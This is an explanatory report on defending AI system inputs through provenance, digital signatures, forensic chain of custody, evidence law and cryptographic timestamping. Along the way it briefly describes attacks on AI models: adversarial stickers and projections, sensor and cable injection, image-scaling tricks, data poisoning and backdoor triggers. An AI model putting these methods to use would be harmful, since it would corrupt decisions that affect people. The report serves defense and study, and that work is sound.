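# Data provenance and tamper evidence as defenses for AI system inputs

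## What does provenance prove about the data an AI system receives?

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what anyone has done to it since. Tamper evidence makes changes to data detectable but does not prevent them. The two are usually combined. A device or a person attaches a provenance record to the data and seals both with cryptography, so that a later change to either can be detected. AI systems now act on images of road signs, medical scans and identity documents, often before any person has looked at them, so someone who can alter an image can influence what the system does.

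In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend provenance as a defense. They advise operators to log the path that data takes through an AI system, check the data for changes in storage and transport, and have each person who revises it sign the revision. A leading standard for photographs, video and sound, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed bundle of statements, called a manifest, to a media file. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these records to training sets, the inputs of a deployed model and the model itself.

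### From scene to model

Suppose a camera on a survey vehicle photographs a stop sign, and a model in a data centre reads the sign from the file hours later. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars' cameras, divides the data's route into the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. It leaves out stored images because self-driving cars act on live ones, but many other AI systems read images from a disk or a network.

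The route begins with light leaving the sign. An attacker can interfere here without touching any electronics. Researchers have put stickers and printed images on objects, projected pictures onto them and aimed lasers at traffic lights. Light from the sign then passes through a lens and a mosaic of colour filters to a grid of light-sensitive cells. A circuit turns the measured brightness into numbers, and many sensors do this line by line. Sound can disturb a movable lens, electromagnetic interference can corrupt the readings, and controlled light can leave stripes across the picture in sensors that read line by line.

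A cable carries the numbers to the image signal processor, which turns the raw mosaic into an ordinary colour picture and may also remove noise, shrink the result and compress it. One study in the survey injected false image data at this cable. After processing, the vehicle stores the file and sends it over a network. Anyone who can write to the disk or intercept the traffic can alter part of the picture without knowing anything about optics. A hospital scan can be altered in the same way between the scanner and the software that reads it.

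In the data centre, a preprocessing program scales the picture to the size the model expects. Researchers have hidden content in large pictures that appears only after this scaling, so the model receives a different picture from the one a person sees on opening the file. After scaling, the picture is an array of numbers in memory, and an intruder who has reached that memory can change the numbers directly.

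### Integrity, authenticity and truth

People who call the stop-sign picture "genuine" may mean that nobody has changed it since the camera signed it (integrity), that it came from the camera named in the record (authenticity), or that a stop sign really stood at that corner (truth). A signature supports integrity and authenticity, but it cannot establish truth, because the camera signs whatever its sensor records, even if the light came from a photograph of a stop sign on a screen. This gap is known as the analog hole.

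Authenticity and integrity have no settled definitions. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines authenticity as a set of facts that a checker can cryptographically verify as untampered, which is close to what this report calls integrity. The NSA guide borrows a broader definition of data integrity from the US intelligence community, one that covers pedigree and lineage as well as the absence of unexpected change. Because products may use these terms differently, anyone comparing two of them has to look at what each one checks.

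A successful provenance check shows that the media has not changed since someone made the manifest. It does not show that the manifest's statements are true, since an entry such as "captured by a camera" is still the signer's claim. This limit is undisputed, even by the standard's sponsors. C2PA (2025) disclaims any judgment on whether provenance data is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), notes that the statements inside a valid record may be wrong and that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

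Camera signatures can help detect some kinds of identity fraud but not others. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people's identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. Some people wore masks, while others used deepfakes, or images and videos of somebody else. If a phone had signed its camera's output, the signature would have been valid even when the face was masked. But if someone submitted a deepfake file in place of camera output, a service that required a camera's signature could have checked for one.

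A missing provenance record doesn't make a picture false. Young and colleagues give the example of citizens who film atrocities on whatever device they have. They also describe how an accurate record can mislead. Someone makes a trivial edit to a real photograph with an AI tool, and the tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. A pipeline that discarded every picture with that label would throw out a genuine photograph.

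### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0 and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db32271, although the two words differ by a single bit in the standard encoding of text. Similarly, making one pixel of a picture one shade lighter produces a hash with no useful relation to the old one. No published method can construct, in any practical time, a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so a receiver who has the right hash can check a file of any size against it.

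The recipient may not have the right hash, because an attacker who replaces the file can compute a new hash and replace that too. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of matched keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, while anyone may have the public key.

RSA, one of the common signature schemes, works even with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator. Let the camera's public key be the pair 33 and 3, and its private key 7. To keep the sums short, let the first digit of the hash stand for the whole of it; for "hello" that digit is 2. The camera signs by raising 2 to the power of its private key and keeping the remainder after division by 33:

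2⁷ = 128, and 128 mod 33 = 29.

The signature is 29. The receiver raises it to the public power:

29³ = 24,389, and 24,389 mod 33 = 2.

That matches the first digit of the hash of "hello", so the check passes. If one bit flips in transit and "Hello" arrives instead, the receiver computes a hash that begins with 1. The signature still gives 2, so the check fails.

Anyone could forge signatures under this toy key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, and anyone can compute the private key from those factors. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in a practical amount of time. Real signatures also cover the whole hash.

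The check shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the data, but not who that holder is. To identify the holder, the receiver needs a certificate, which is a short statement, such as "the public key 33 and 3 belongs to camera 417", that a certificate authority has signed with its own key. Authorities can certify other authorities, forming a chain. A root authority might certify the camera maker, the maker certifies camera 417, and the camera signs the picture. A receiver who has only the root's public key can then verify each signature in turn. Web browsers verify sites in this way, and C2PA uses the same kind of certificate with its own list of approved authorities. If the maker carelessly certifies an impostor's key, every signature still verifies, but the receiver draws the wrong conclusion about which device signed the data.

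### Where on the route a signature helps

A signature can reveal tampering only if it happens between the signing and the check. In C2PA's example, a camera embeds the manifest in the finished JPEG file, after the image processor has run. Sensor-level signing happens earlier, in the sensor chip. The table compares the two, assuming the data centre checks the signature when the file arrives.

| Where someone alters the picture | Sensor chip signs | Camera signs the finished file |
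|---|---|---|
| Scene, lens or light-sensitive cells | Missed | Missed |
| Cable to the image processor | Caught | Missed |
| Image processor | Caught, but so is every legitimate adjustment | Missed |
| Storage and network | Caught | Caught |
| Preprocessing and model input, after the check | Missed | Missed |

The image processor normally changes nearly every pixel, so its output no longer matches the data the sensor signed. A system that signs in the sensor must therefore either keep the raw data for comparison or have the processor sign a record of what it did.

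The top row matters a great deal for vehicles. Kühr and colleagues rated 38 published attacks and noted where each one enters. Thirty-two enter through the physical world, before any signature could exist, five through software at the application end, and one through the cable. These proportions are discouraging for cameras that feed a model live. They don't represent AI systems in general, because they are counts of research papers and the survey excludes stored images, where signatures are most useful.

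The cable attack is the one case in which signing in the sensor clearly beats signing the file. It needs several experts, custom equipment and access within ten centimetres, and it received the lowest risk rating. That rating assumes an outsider is attacking somebody else's car. An owner who wants a camera to sign false pictures can work on it at a bench for as long as necessary.

### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

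Signatures are tamper-evident, like a paper seal over the lid of a jar, rather than tamper-resistant, like a safe. An attacker can still alter or delete a signed picture, and a failed check will not restore the original. Signatures also reveal tampering only if somebody checks them. An attacker can also remove the provenance record and leave an ordinary unsigned file, so a pipeline that treats unsigned pictures like signed ones gains very little.

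Developers must decide separately how a system should respond to a failed check. The NSA guide tells them to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check, which is sensible when aborting only causes a delay. A moving car, however, still needs camera input while someone investigates the failure. If it discards every frame that fails, an attacker who only wants to block that input needs to flip just one bit per frame.

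Tamper evidence in the data depends on protecting the private key and the program that uses it from tampering. Young and colleagues find this protection uneven. Most platforms have hardware that stops an intruder from copying the key, but they do much less to stop an unauthorized program from using it on the device. On an ordinary PC, the owner can replace any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones are better protected because Android and iOS can recognise a device whose owner has broken its built-in restrictions and can shield one application from another. For conventional offline cameras, the Microsoft team concludes that high-confidence results are not feasible without a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that handles the keys.

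### Detection and robust training

Provenance is one of several defenses against altered inputs. The European Broadcasting Union argues for using it alongside tools that help journalists spot manipulated media (EBU, 2025). Detection tools that examine the content itself look for traces left by editing or generation. They can be used on any file, including one from a camera that doesn't sign its files, but they depend on the forger leaving traces that the detector can recognize.

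Another approach is to train the model so that altered inputs do less harm. The typical threat is an adversarial example, an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes the model give the wrong answer. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size. Vassilev and colleagues count both among the few defenses that have held up, after researchers defeated many others, including ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Both reduce accuracy and require more computing time, and Vassilev and colleagues describe building a model that resists such attacks while staying accurate as an open problem.

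Hash checks and robust models protect against mostly different attacks. A hash check detects a one-bit change as reliably as a large one, whereas smoothing offers no guarantee once the change exceeds its limit. But an image of a real stop sign with a sticker on it passes every hash check, and a more robust model is more likely to help. Sometimes the attacker is the rightful author of the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that attackers evaded by cropping, masking or blurring images. Those pages were fraudulent from the start, so a signature would at most have identified who made them.

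### Tampering in training and in operation

An attacker can alter the data a model learns from or the data it later acts on. Altering the training data is called data poisoning, and it can corrupt the model's answers long after the attack. Altering a later input affects the decision the model makes on that input. Some attacks require both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, then shows the trained model the same pattern to trigger an error. C2PA uses "poisoning" for tampering at either stage, but here it refers only to training data.

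Signature checks work under different conditions in training and in operation. A developer can spend days verifying a training set, but much of the data may come from strangers who never signed it. In operation, the check has to finish before the model acts, but the operator often owns the cameras that supply the data and can decide in advance which keys to accept.

That advantage disappears when outsiders supply the inputs. C2PA suggests that a valid signature traceable to the sensing device gives assurance that an input is not part of an attempt to copy the model or extract what it has learned. This seems to overstate what the signature shows. Such attempts work by sending the model many chosen inputs and studying its answers, and a person with a genuine signing camera can choose what it records.

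## How do forensic examiners keep evidence trustworthy?

Police laboratories have protected digital evidence from tampering since long before cameras could sign photographs. They use a chain of custody, a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. It relies on hashes, but also on sealed bags, locked rooms and people who can testify about what they did.

The international standard for this work is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). BSI (2012), the British standards body, lists its identical edition as current but under review. The US counterpart, from the standards agency NIST, is the *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Grance, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written mainly for teams that investigate break-ins on their own organisation's computers.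 The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic practitioners, published the more recent *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisitions* (2023).

### From the desk to the laboratory

Suppose police search an office and find an external hard drive and a phone. They first identify which devices may hold evidence and note each one's make, serial number and condition. They then collect the devices, and a laboratory later acquires the data by copying it. Preservation, the last of the four activities in the ISO/IEC standard, continues throughout.

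Unlike an unplugged drive, a seized phone keeps changing while it is connected to a network. New data can overwrite traces of deleted messages, and the owner may be able to erase the phone remotely. Officers therefore switch off its radio connections or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. They also put each device in a numbered bag with a seal that tears visibly when opened.

From then on, every handover goes into a log. ISO/IEC devotes an annex to the minimum documentation for transfers. The standard's custody record identifies the item, everyone who had access to it, when and where they had it, and why it left storage. For the hard drive, the log might look like this:

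| Time | Who has the drive | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:40 | Officer | Labels the drive and seals it in bag 1182 |
| 3 March, 17:30 | Store clerk | Checks that the seal on bag 1182 is intact and shelves it |
| 5 March, 10:05 | Examiner | Opens bag 1182, hashes the drive and copies it |
| 5 March, 15:20 | Store clerk | Receives the drive in new bag 1207 |

The log lists a holder for the drive at every moment, but no entry shows where the drive was during the nearly eight hours the officer had it on 3 March. The clerk's note about the seal is the only evidence that nobody opened the bag in that time.

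On 5 March the examiner connects the drive to a laboratory computer through a write-blocker, a device that lets the computer read the drive but stops any command that would change it. Without one, plugging in the drive can alter it, because an ordinary operating system may update file dates or write new files. Under the Digital Evidence Section's *Technical Procedure for Evidence Acquisition in Computer Forensic Examinations* (2019), one crime laboratory's written instructions, the examiner first copies a control drive. The examiner then attaches the evidence through a write-blocker and takes an initial hash before copying it.

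That copy, called a forensic image, normally covers every readable part of the drive, including areas that still hold remnants of deleted files. The examiner hashes the image and compares the result with the initial hash. If the two match, the drive can go back to the store while the examiner works on a duplicate of the image. Before analysis begins, perhaps months later, the examiner hashes the duplicate and compares the result with the value from 5 March. An expert for the defense can make the same comparison.

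Like a signature, the hash reveals only changes made after it was taken. If the officer had added a file to the drive during those unexplained hours, every check from 5 March onwards would still have passed. Until acquisition, the evidence depends on a seal and a log, which are much weaker than a hash, so it is better to take the hash early.

Someone who can replace the image might also replace the recorded hash, so the laboratory can give the hash to the other side's lawyers on the day it acquires the image, or have a timestamp authority sign the hash.

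This procedure works poorly on phones. An examiner usually cannot remove the storage chip and read it through a write-blocker, because the phone encrypts its storage with keys that never leave the device. The phone has to be running during the copy, and a running phone keeps changing its own files, so two extractions an hour apart may have different hashes even if nobody has tampered with the phone. The hash then shows only that the extracted data has not changed since extraction. Solid-state drives have a milder form of this problem because their controllers can erase deleted data whenever they have power, even behind a write-blocker.

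The ISO/IEC standard requires the custody record to explain any unavoidable change and name the person responsible. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* says collectors can deviate from its advice and still get defensible results, but should thoroughly document the situation and their actions.

### What US courts ask for

A party that offers evidence in a US federal court must show that the item is what the party says it is, for example an exact copy of the drive from the defendant's desk. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low threshold. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. Testimony from someone who recognises the item is often enough.

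Since December 2017, parties have also been able to meet this requirement with a written certificate. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hash values, according to the official note to the rule. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a server's list of connections, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. In both cases, the other side receives notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

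Such a certificate, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the contents are true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, similarly says that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers the authenticity of computer output but does not assure its reliability.

Because the threshold is low, a gap in custody seldom keeps evidence out of a trial. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court repeated the rule that such gaps normally affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. It added that prosecutors need not call everyone who handled an item. In the hard drive example, the defense could question the officer about the missing hours, and the prosecution could point to the intact seal. A reasonable jury could believe either side, so the judge would probably admit the drive and let the jurors decide how far to trust it.

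Judges tend to ask for more proof of custody when an item looks like any other of its kind. One bag of white powder looks like another, so the custody record may be all that connects it to the defendant. A hash can distinguish a digital file from others once someone has computed it.

### Proposed rules for deepfakes and AI output

Deepfakes make the low threshold harder to defend, because an honest witness may mistake a generated voice for a real person's. The advisory committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would address this in two steps. A party alleging AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, so merely calling the item a deepfake would not be enough. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would ordinarily not meet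 that standard.

Custody could matter more under this rule than it does now. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, has proposed a list of facts that could support the initial challenge, including missing metadata, the absence of the original file, and custody gaps that gave someone an opportunity to tamper. A gap that the jury would weigh today could therefore help raise the standard for admission. It probably couldn't do so alone, since an opportunity to tamper is not evidence that anybody used AI.

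In May 2026 the committee decided that no amendment was needed for now, but that it would keep refining the draft in case one became necessary. One reason was a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Of the 931 judges who responded, Brinsa reports, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those judges had seen it happen only once. The survey is a reasonable argument against haste, but it is a poor measure of how many fakes reach court, because it leaves out any fake that nobody questioned. It also excluded state courts.

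When the committee met again in October, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told members that a scientific method for detecting AI images was unlikely to exist in the future. If that forecast is right, courts will have to rely more heavily on a file's history. However, Anderson's work at OpenAI includes content provenance, the approach the forecast favours.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that openly comes from an AI system, such as a facial-recognition match that a party offers without an expert. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as an expert witness must. During the public comment period, critics argued that the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The committee narrowed it to artificial intelligence and added that the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system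 produced its output. A draft note advises judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result, which would be similar to a custody inquiry into the AI system.

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee did not release the new draft for comment and that its parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June. Before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

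Canada has so far relied on existing law. Non-binding guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council applies the familiar tests of authentication, custody and cross-examination to synthetic media. It warns judges about both fakes and false claims that genuine evidence is fake, as Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

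### When custody fails

In June 2011 Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, took 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out, then forged a colleague's initials in the logbook. The log helped other staff notice the irregularity, but no one could tell from it which test results were sound. Dookhan had handled tens of thousands of samples since 2003, and investigators found that some of the reported results were for samples Dookhan had never tested. Dookhan had also contaminated samples to make them test positive. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases.

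Most of that damage came from false testing, which custody logs aren't designed to catch. The log recorded that Dookhan had a sample, but not what she did with it. An AI pipeline has the same gap if it logs which program opened a file but not how the program changed it.

In spring 2021, a Dallas city technician accidentally deleted about 22 terabytes of files, including evidence, while moving police archives out of cloud storage. The city recovered only roughly 14 terabytes. Prosecutors did not learn of the loss until August, and officials estimated that it might affect some 17,500 cases. With a list of hashes, the city could have identified the missing files at once, but it would have needed a second copy to restore them.

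### Apps for human-rights evidence

War-crimes investigators often depend on photographs and videos from bystanders who may never appear in court. Many of these files arrive through messaging services that compress pictures and remove metadata, so the chain of custody starts late. Capture apps are designed to start it at the moment of recording.

ProofMode grew out of work that the human-rights group WITNESS and the software developers of the Guardian Project began about fifteen years ago. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that they were responding to claims that real footage from places such as Syria was false. When someone takes a picture, ProofMode computes its hash, gathers data such as the time, location and nearby networks, and signs the result with a key on the phone. The user keeps the file and decides who sees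 it.

eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, puts an organisation in charge of custody. Users record with a camera inside the app and cannot import pictures from elsewhere. The app hashes each recording, adds the time and location, and sends an encrypted copy to a secure server. The organisation's lawyers review the material there and can explain to a court how the system works. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity in a case that included photographs from the app. The judges also heard from victims, so the verdict doesn't show how far the photographs would have carried the case by themselves.

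Unlike ProofMode's design, the central server gives the court an independent custodian to question. But users must trust one organisation with material that could endanger them, and location data adds to that danger. Gregory, who helped develop ProofMode, praises a newer Apple system for verifying pictures without location data, which can be inaccurate and compromise privacy. Both apps also depend on the phone's protections, since someone who controls the phone's software may be able to feed them a false picture or location.

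Most footage of atrocities never passes through a capture app. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley published the *Berkeley Protocol* in 2020 for material that investigators find online. An investigator saves the video file, its web address, the page's source code and an image of the whole page. The investigator also hashes the material and records who collected it and when. The chain of custody begins at the download, so to learn about anything earlier, the investigator has to study the uploader, the file and the scene, for instance by comparing buildings in the video with satellite images.

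### What carries over to AI systems

A developer who gathers training pictures from the web is in much the same position as that investigator and can take the same first steps. Software can easily hash every file on arrival and log every later transfer. This log can be more complete than a paper one because nobody has to remember to sign it.

An automated log loses some of the protection of having two people at each handover. The officer and the store clerk can contradict each other about the state of the seal. In a data centre, one administrator may control both the files and the log, and could alter a file without forging anyone's initials. Operators can restore some of the separation by having another team or an outside service keep the log.

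The volume of data is harder to deal with. One camera running at 30 frames per second produces about 2.6 million frames a day. Forensic guidance allows exceptions as long as somebody writes down what happened and why, but nobody can do that for every irregular frame. The operator has to set a rule in advance for how the system handles problems such as a missing log entry, and that rule will sometimes be wrong in ways an examiner would have noticed.

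Courts can accept doubtful evidence because a trial follows. The other side's lawyers have a reason to look for weaknesses, often have months to find them, and can question the officer about those eight hours. A model may act on an image within a fraction of a second, and the people its decision affects may never see that image. An operator who adopts the courts' low threshold therefore needs a substitute for the trial.

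The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that an AI system can't be cross-examined. People who understand the system can testify about it, but they may know little about the particular input. In comments in the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union points out that even an accurate technology can go wrong in one case because nobody calibrated the device or updated its software. Answering that objection requires records from the day the device was used, so an operator who expects to defend a decision has to keep the device's maintenance history along with the hashes.

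Even complete records begin only when someone collects the evidence. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI produced the fabrication. If agents had hashed the material on receipt, sealed it and logged every transfer, their records would have been accurate even though the material was fabricated.

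## How can a timestamp prove when data existed?

A laboratory that hashes a drive on 5 March may have to convince a court a year later that it didn't record the hash in April. The date in its log comes from its own staff or computer clock, and whoever controls those can change the date. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of Bellcore asked how to date a file without having to trust its owner or any single service.

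Paper itself offers some protection against tampering. An inventor can record an idea in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and have a notary stamp them regularly. Adding a page later would probably leave marks, whereas someone can change a digital file without leaving a trace.

A service could record when documents existed by keeping a copy of each one with the date it arrived. Haber and Stornetta found four faults in this "digital safety-deposit box". The service can read the documents, it has to store them all, it may lose or misdate some, and it may conspire with a customer to lie about a date. Sending only a hash solves the first two problems. If the service signs the hash together with the time and returns the result, the customer can check it for mistakes immediately, and the service doesn't need to keep anything. However, the service could still conspire with a customer to sign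 a false time.

### Linked certificates and random witnesses

Their first answer was to link the certificates in a chain. If Alice, Bob and Carol submit hashes in that order on Monday, Bob's certificate includes Alice's hash and Carol's includes Bob's. To backdate Dave's document to Monday, the service would have to fit it into a chain that other customers already hold, where Carol's certificate lists Bob's hash as the one before hers. The service also can't prepare a certificate for Friday in advance, because it must include the requests that arrive just before it. Anyone who doubts Bob's date can ask Carol for her certificate, then the next customer for theirs, and so on for as long as they like.

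A dishonest service could still fabricate a chain longer than a doubter is willing to check. Mike Just describes a collusion attack on the scheme in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*. The chain also depends on customers keeping their certificates, although losing one is less serious in a variant that links each certificate to several neighbours.

The second answer needs no central service. A program uses the document's hash to pick witnesses from a public directory in a way the document's owner can't control, and each witness signs the hash and the current time. To get a false date, the owner needs a document whose hash selects only dishonest witnesses. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory are dishonest and the scheme requires k witnesses, the owner must try about (1/ε)ᵏ documents. If one person in ten is dishonest, 20 witnesses force the owner to make about 10²⁰ attempts. Even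 if nine in ten are dishonest, about 440 witnesses give the same protection. The drawback is that all 440 witnesses must respond promptly to each timestamp request.

### A signed time from one authority

The internet's standard timestamp protocol, RFC 3161, again relies on a single trusted service, the timestamp authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes the exchange, which would work as follows for the laboratory's copy of the drive.

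1. The laboratory hashes the copy and sends the authority the hash, preferably with a large random number that it has never used before.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never receives the copy itself.
3. The authority puts the hash, the random number, the time and a serial number into a token, signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else, and sends it back.
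4. The laboratory checks the signature, the authority's certificate, and that the hash and random number are the ones it sent. The random number stops an intruder from passing off an old reply as a new one.

A year later, an expert for the defense can hash the copy, compare the result with the hash in the token and verify the authority's signature. If both checks pass and the authority is honest, the copy existed by the time given in the token.

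The time in a timestamp token has a margin of error. If a token gives 10:42:07 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created it between 10:42:06 and 10:42:08. If two such tokens have times a second and a half apart, you can't tell which came first unless the authority guarantees that its tokens are in order.

The token also doesn't show who made the data. The protocol forbids the authority from including the requester's identity in the token, and anyone who copies a photograph can have its hash timestamped.

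C2PA uses these tokens to date a camera's signature. Once the camera's certificate has expired, a checker needs to know whether the camera signed before the expiry date. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, compares the authority to an independent witness. However, the token dates only what the camera's signature covers, and Buchanan made a C2PA file with a valid timestamp in which the signature covered none of the picture.

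RFC 3161 does not prevent a dishonest authority from signing the wrong time, which is the problem Haber and Stornetta set out to solve. Someone who steals the authority's key can also sign false times. RFC 3161 states that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the honest ones, unless other evidence separates them from forgeries. The authority's own record of the tokens it issued may help, or a second token from a different authority, which takes only one more request.

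### Hash trees and public logs

Stamping a camera's daily frames one by one would take 2.6 million tokens, one per frame. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) showed how one timestamp can cover any number of files by using a hash tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had invented for another purpose.

To timestamp four frames, A, B, C and D, a program first hashes each one. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result to get AB, then does the same with C and D to get CD. It then joins AB and CD and hashes the result to get a single value, the root. Only the root goes to the timestamp authority.

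The owner can later prove that C was in the tree by producing C, the hash of D and the value AB. The checker hashes C, combines it with the hash of D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root in the token, C was one of the original frames. Changing one bit of C would change its hash, and therefore CD and the root.

Each doubling of the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings make room for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for any one of 1,000,000 records takes 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The checker doesn't need to see the other 999,999 records, which matters if they are private, such as medical scans.

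Large trees date their contents less precisely. If the camera's operator builds one tree a day, each proof takes 22 hashes, but the root doesn't exist until midnight, so the token shows only that a frame from the morning existed by midnight. A tree for every minute holds 1,800 frames and needs 11 hashes per proof. It dates each frame to within about a minute of capture but requires 1,440 tokens a day.

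An operator can publish the root instead of relying on an authority's signature. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing it in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. Surety, a company that grew out of this work, began printing hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995. To backdate a document, a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries all over the country.

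A public log keeps its records in one growing tree and publishes a new root at regular intervals. It is append-only, meaning the operator can add records but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The operator shows this with another short list of hashes, which anyone can use to verify that the new tree contains all of the old one. This protection depends on outsiders who keep the old roots and compare them with each other. Without them, the operator could show one version of the log to a court and another to the defendant.

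The web already relies on such logs. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue for websites, and a site's owner can search the logs for any issued to an impostor. Logs can also cover software. According to a statement reproduced on ComputerBase, Apple has promised to record measurements of all the code that runs on Private Cloud Compute, its servers for confidential processing, in an append-only log. Researchers could then compare the software on the servers with the published versions.

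Haber and Stornetta saw a further advantage in stamping everything as it arrives. A company with thousands of documents a day doesn't know which will later prove embarrassing, and by the time it finds out, it is too late to alter them undetected. Similarly, if an operator stamps every image its model receives and someone disputes a decision six months later, even an administrator who controls both the files and the log can't swap the image without detection.

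### Adding an earliest time

A token sets only the latest time at which the data could have been created. Anyone can get a valid token today for a ten-year-old photograph. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged this and concluded that a timestamp is generally evidence only that a document has not been backdated.

For an AI system that acts on current images, the greater danger is often an old picture presented as new. Someone who wants to insure a dented car could send the insurer's model a photograph taken last year, before the damage, with a genuine timestamp token from this morning.

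Bayer and colleagues explain that something can be shown to have been made after a certain moment only if it includes information that nobody could have predicted before then. Kidnappers photograph hostages with the day's newspaper for this reason. A fresh timestamp token can serve the same purpose, since nobody can compute the timestamping authority's signature in advance. If a camera signs a picture together with a token from 14:02, it must have signed them after 14:02.

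The pixels could still be older than the signature. If someone could make the camera combine last year's pixels with this morning's token, the token would date the combination, not the capture. The earliest possible capture time is therefore only as reliable as the hardware that connects the token to the capture.

Apple (2026) uses tokens in this way in Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The phone requests a token from Apple's timestamp service every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one, which sets the earliest time the next picture could have been taken. After the capture, the phone requests a second token to set the latest time, and it includes both tokens in the signed record with the sensor data. The sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, as part of a design meant to keep the phone's software from altering them.

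With a good connection, the gap between the two times is short. If the phone receives a token at 14:02, the owner takes a picture at 14:11, and the second token arrives a few seconds later, the record shows that the owner took it between 14:02 and 14:11. The insurer can rule out last year's photograph, and could also reject any picture it receives more than an hour after the later time.

A phone without a connection gives a much wider range. Say a surveyor's phone receives its last token at 08:50, then loses its signal until 17:30. The surveyor photographs a damaged bridge at 13:00. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that Apple can add the later timestamp once the phone is back online. The earliest time is presumably still the 08:50 token, since the phone has nothing newer. The record then places the photo within a period of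 eight hours and forty minutes. That shows which day the surveyor took it, but if a storm hit the bridge at noon, the record can't show whether the photo was taken before or after.

Someone who deliberately keeps a phone offline only widens this range, and the checker can see how wide it is. An operator can set a limit, such as 30 minutes, and send anything with a wider range to a person for review. The surveyor's genuine picture would exceed that limit, so a strict limit is a poor choice for a system that must work where reception is bad.

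### A trusted clock inside the phone

Google's Pixel 10 handles the same situation by using its own built-in timestamp authority. The phone keeps a clock in a secure part of its hardware, separate from the Android clock that the user can set. According to Google (2025), the phone synchronises this clock regularly while it is online and keeps it running offline. When the user presses the shutter, the phone signs a timestamp itself.

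The surveyor's picture of the bridge would therefore have a timestamp of 13:00, an hour after the storm. Haber and Stornetta proposed something similar for phone calls and stock trades, making the timestamp part of the event itself to rule out both earlier and later times. But the clock runs only while the phone has power. If the battery had died at noon and the surveyor had restarted the phone with a spare, the phone would presumably have had no trusted time until it reconnected.

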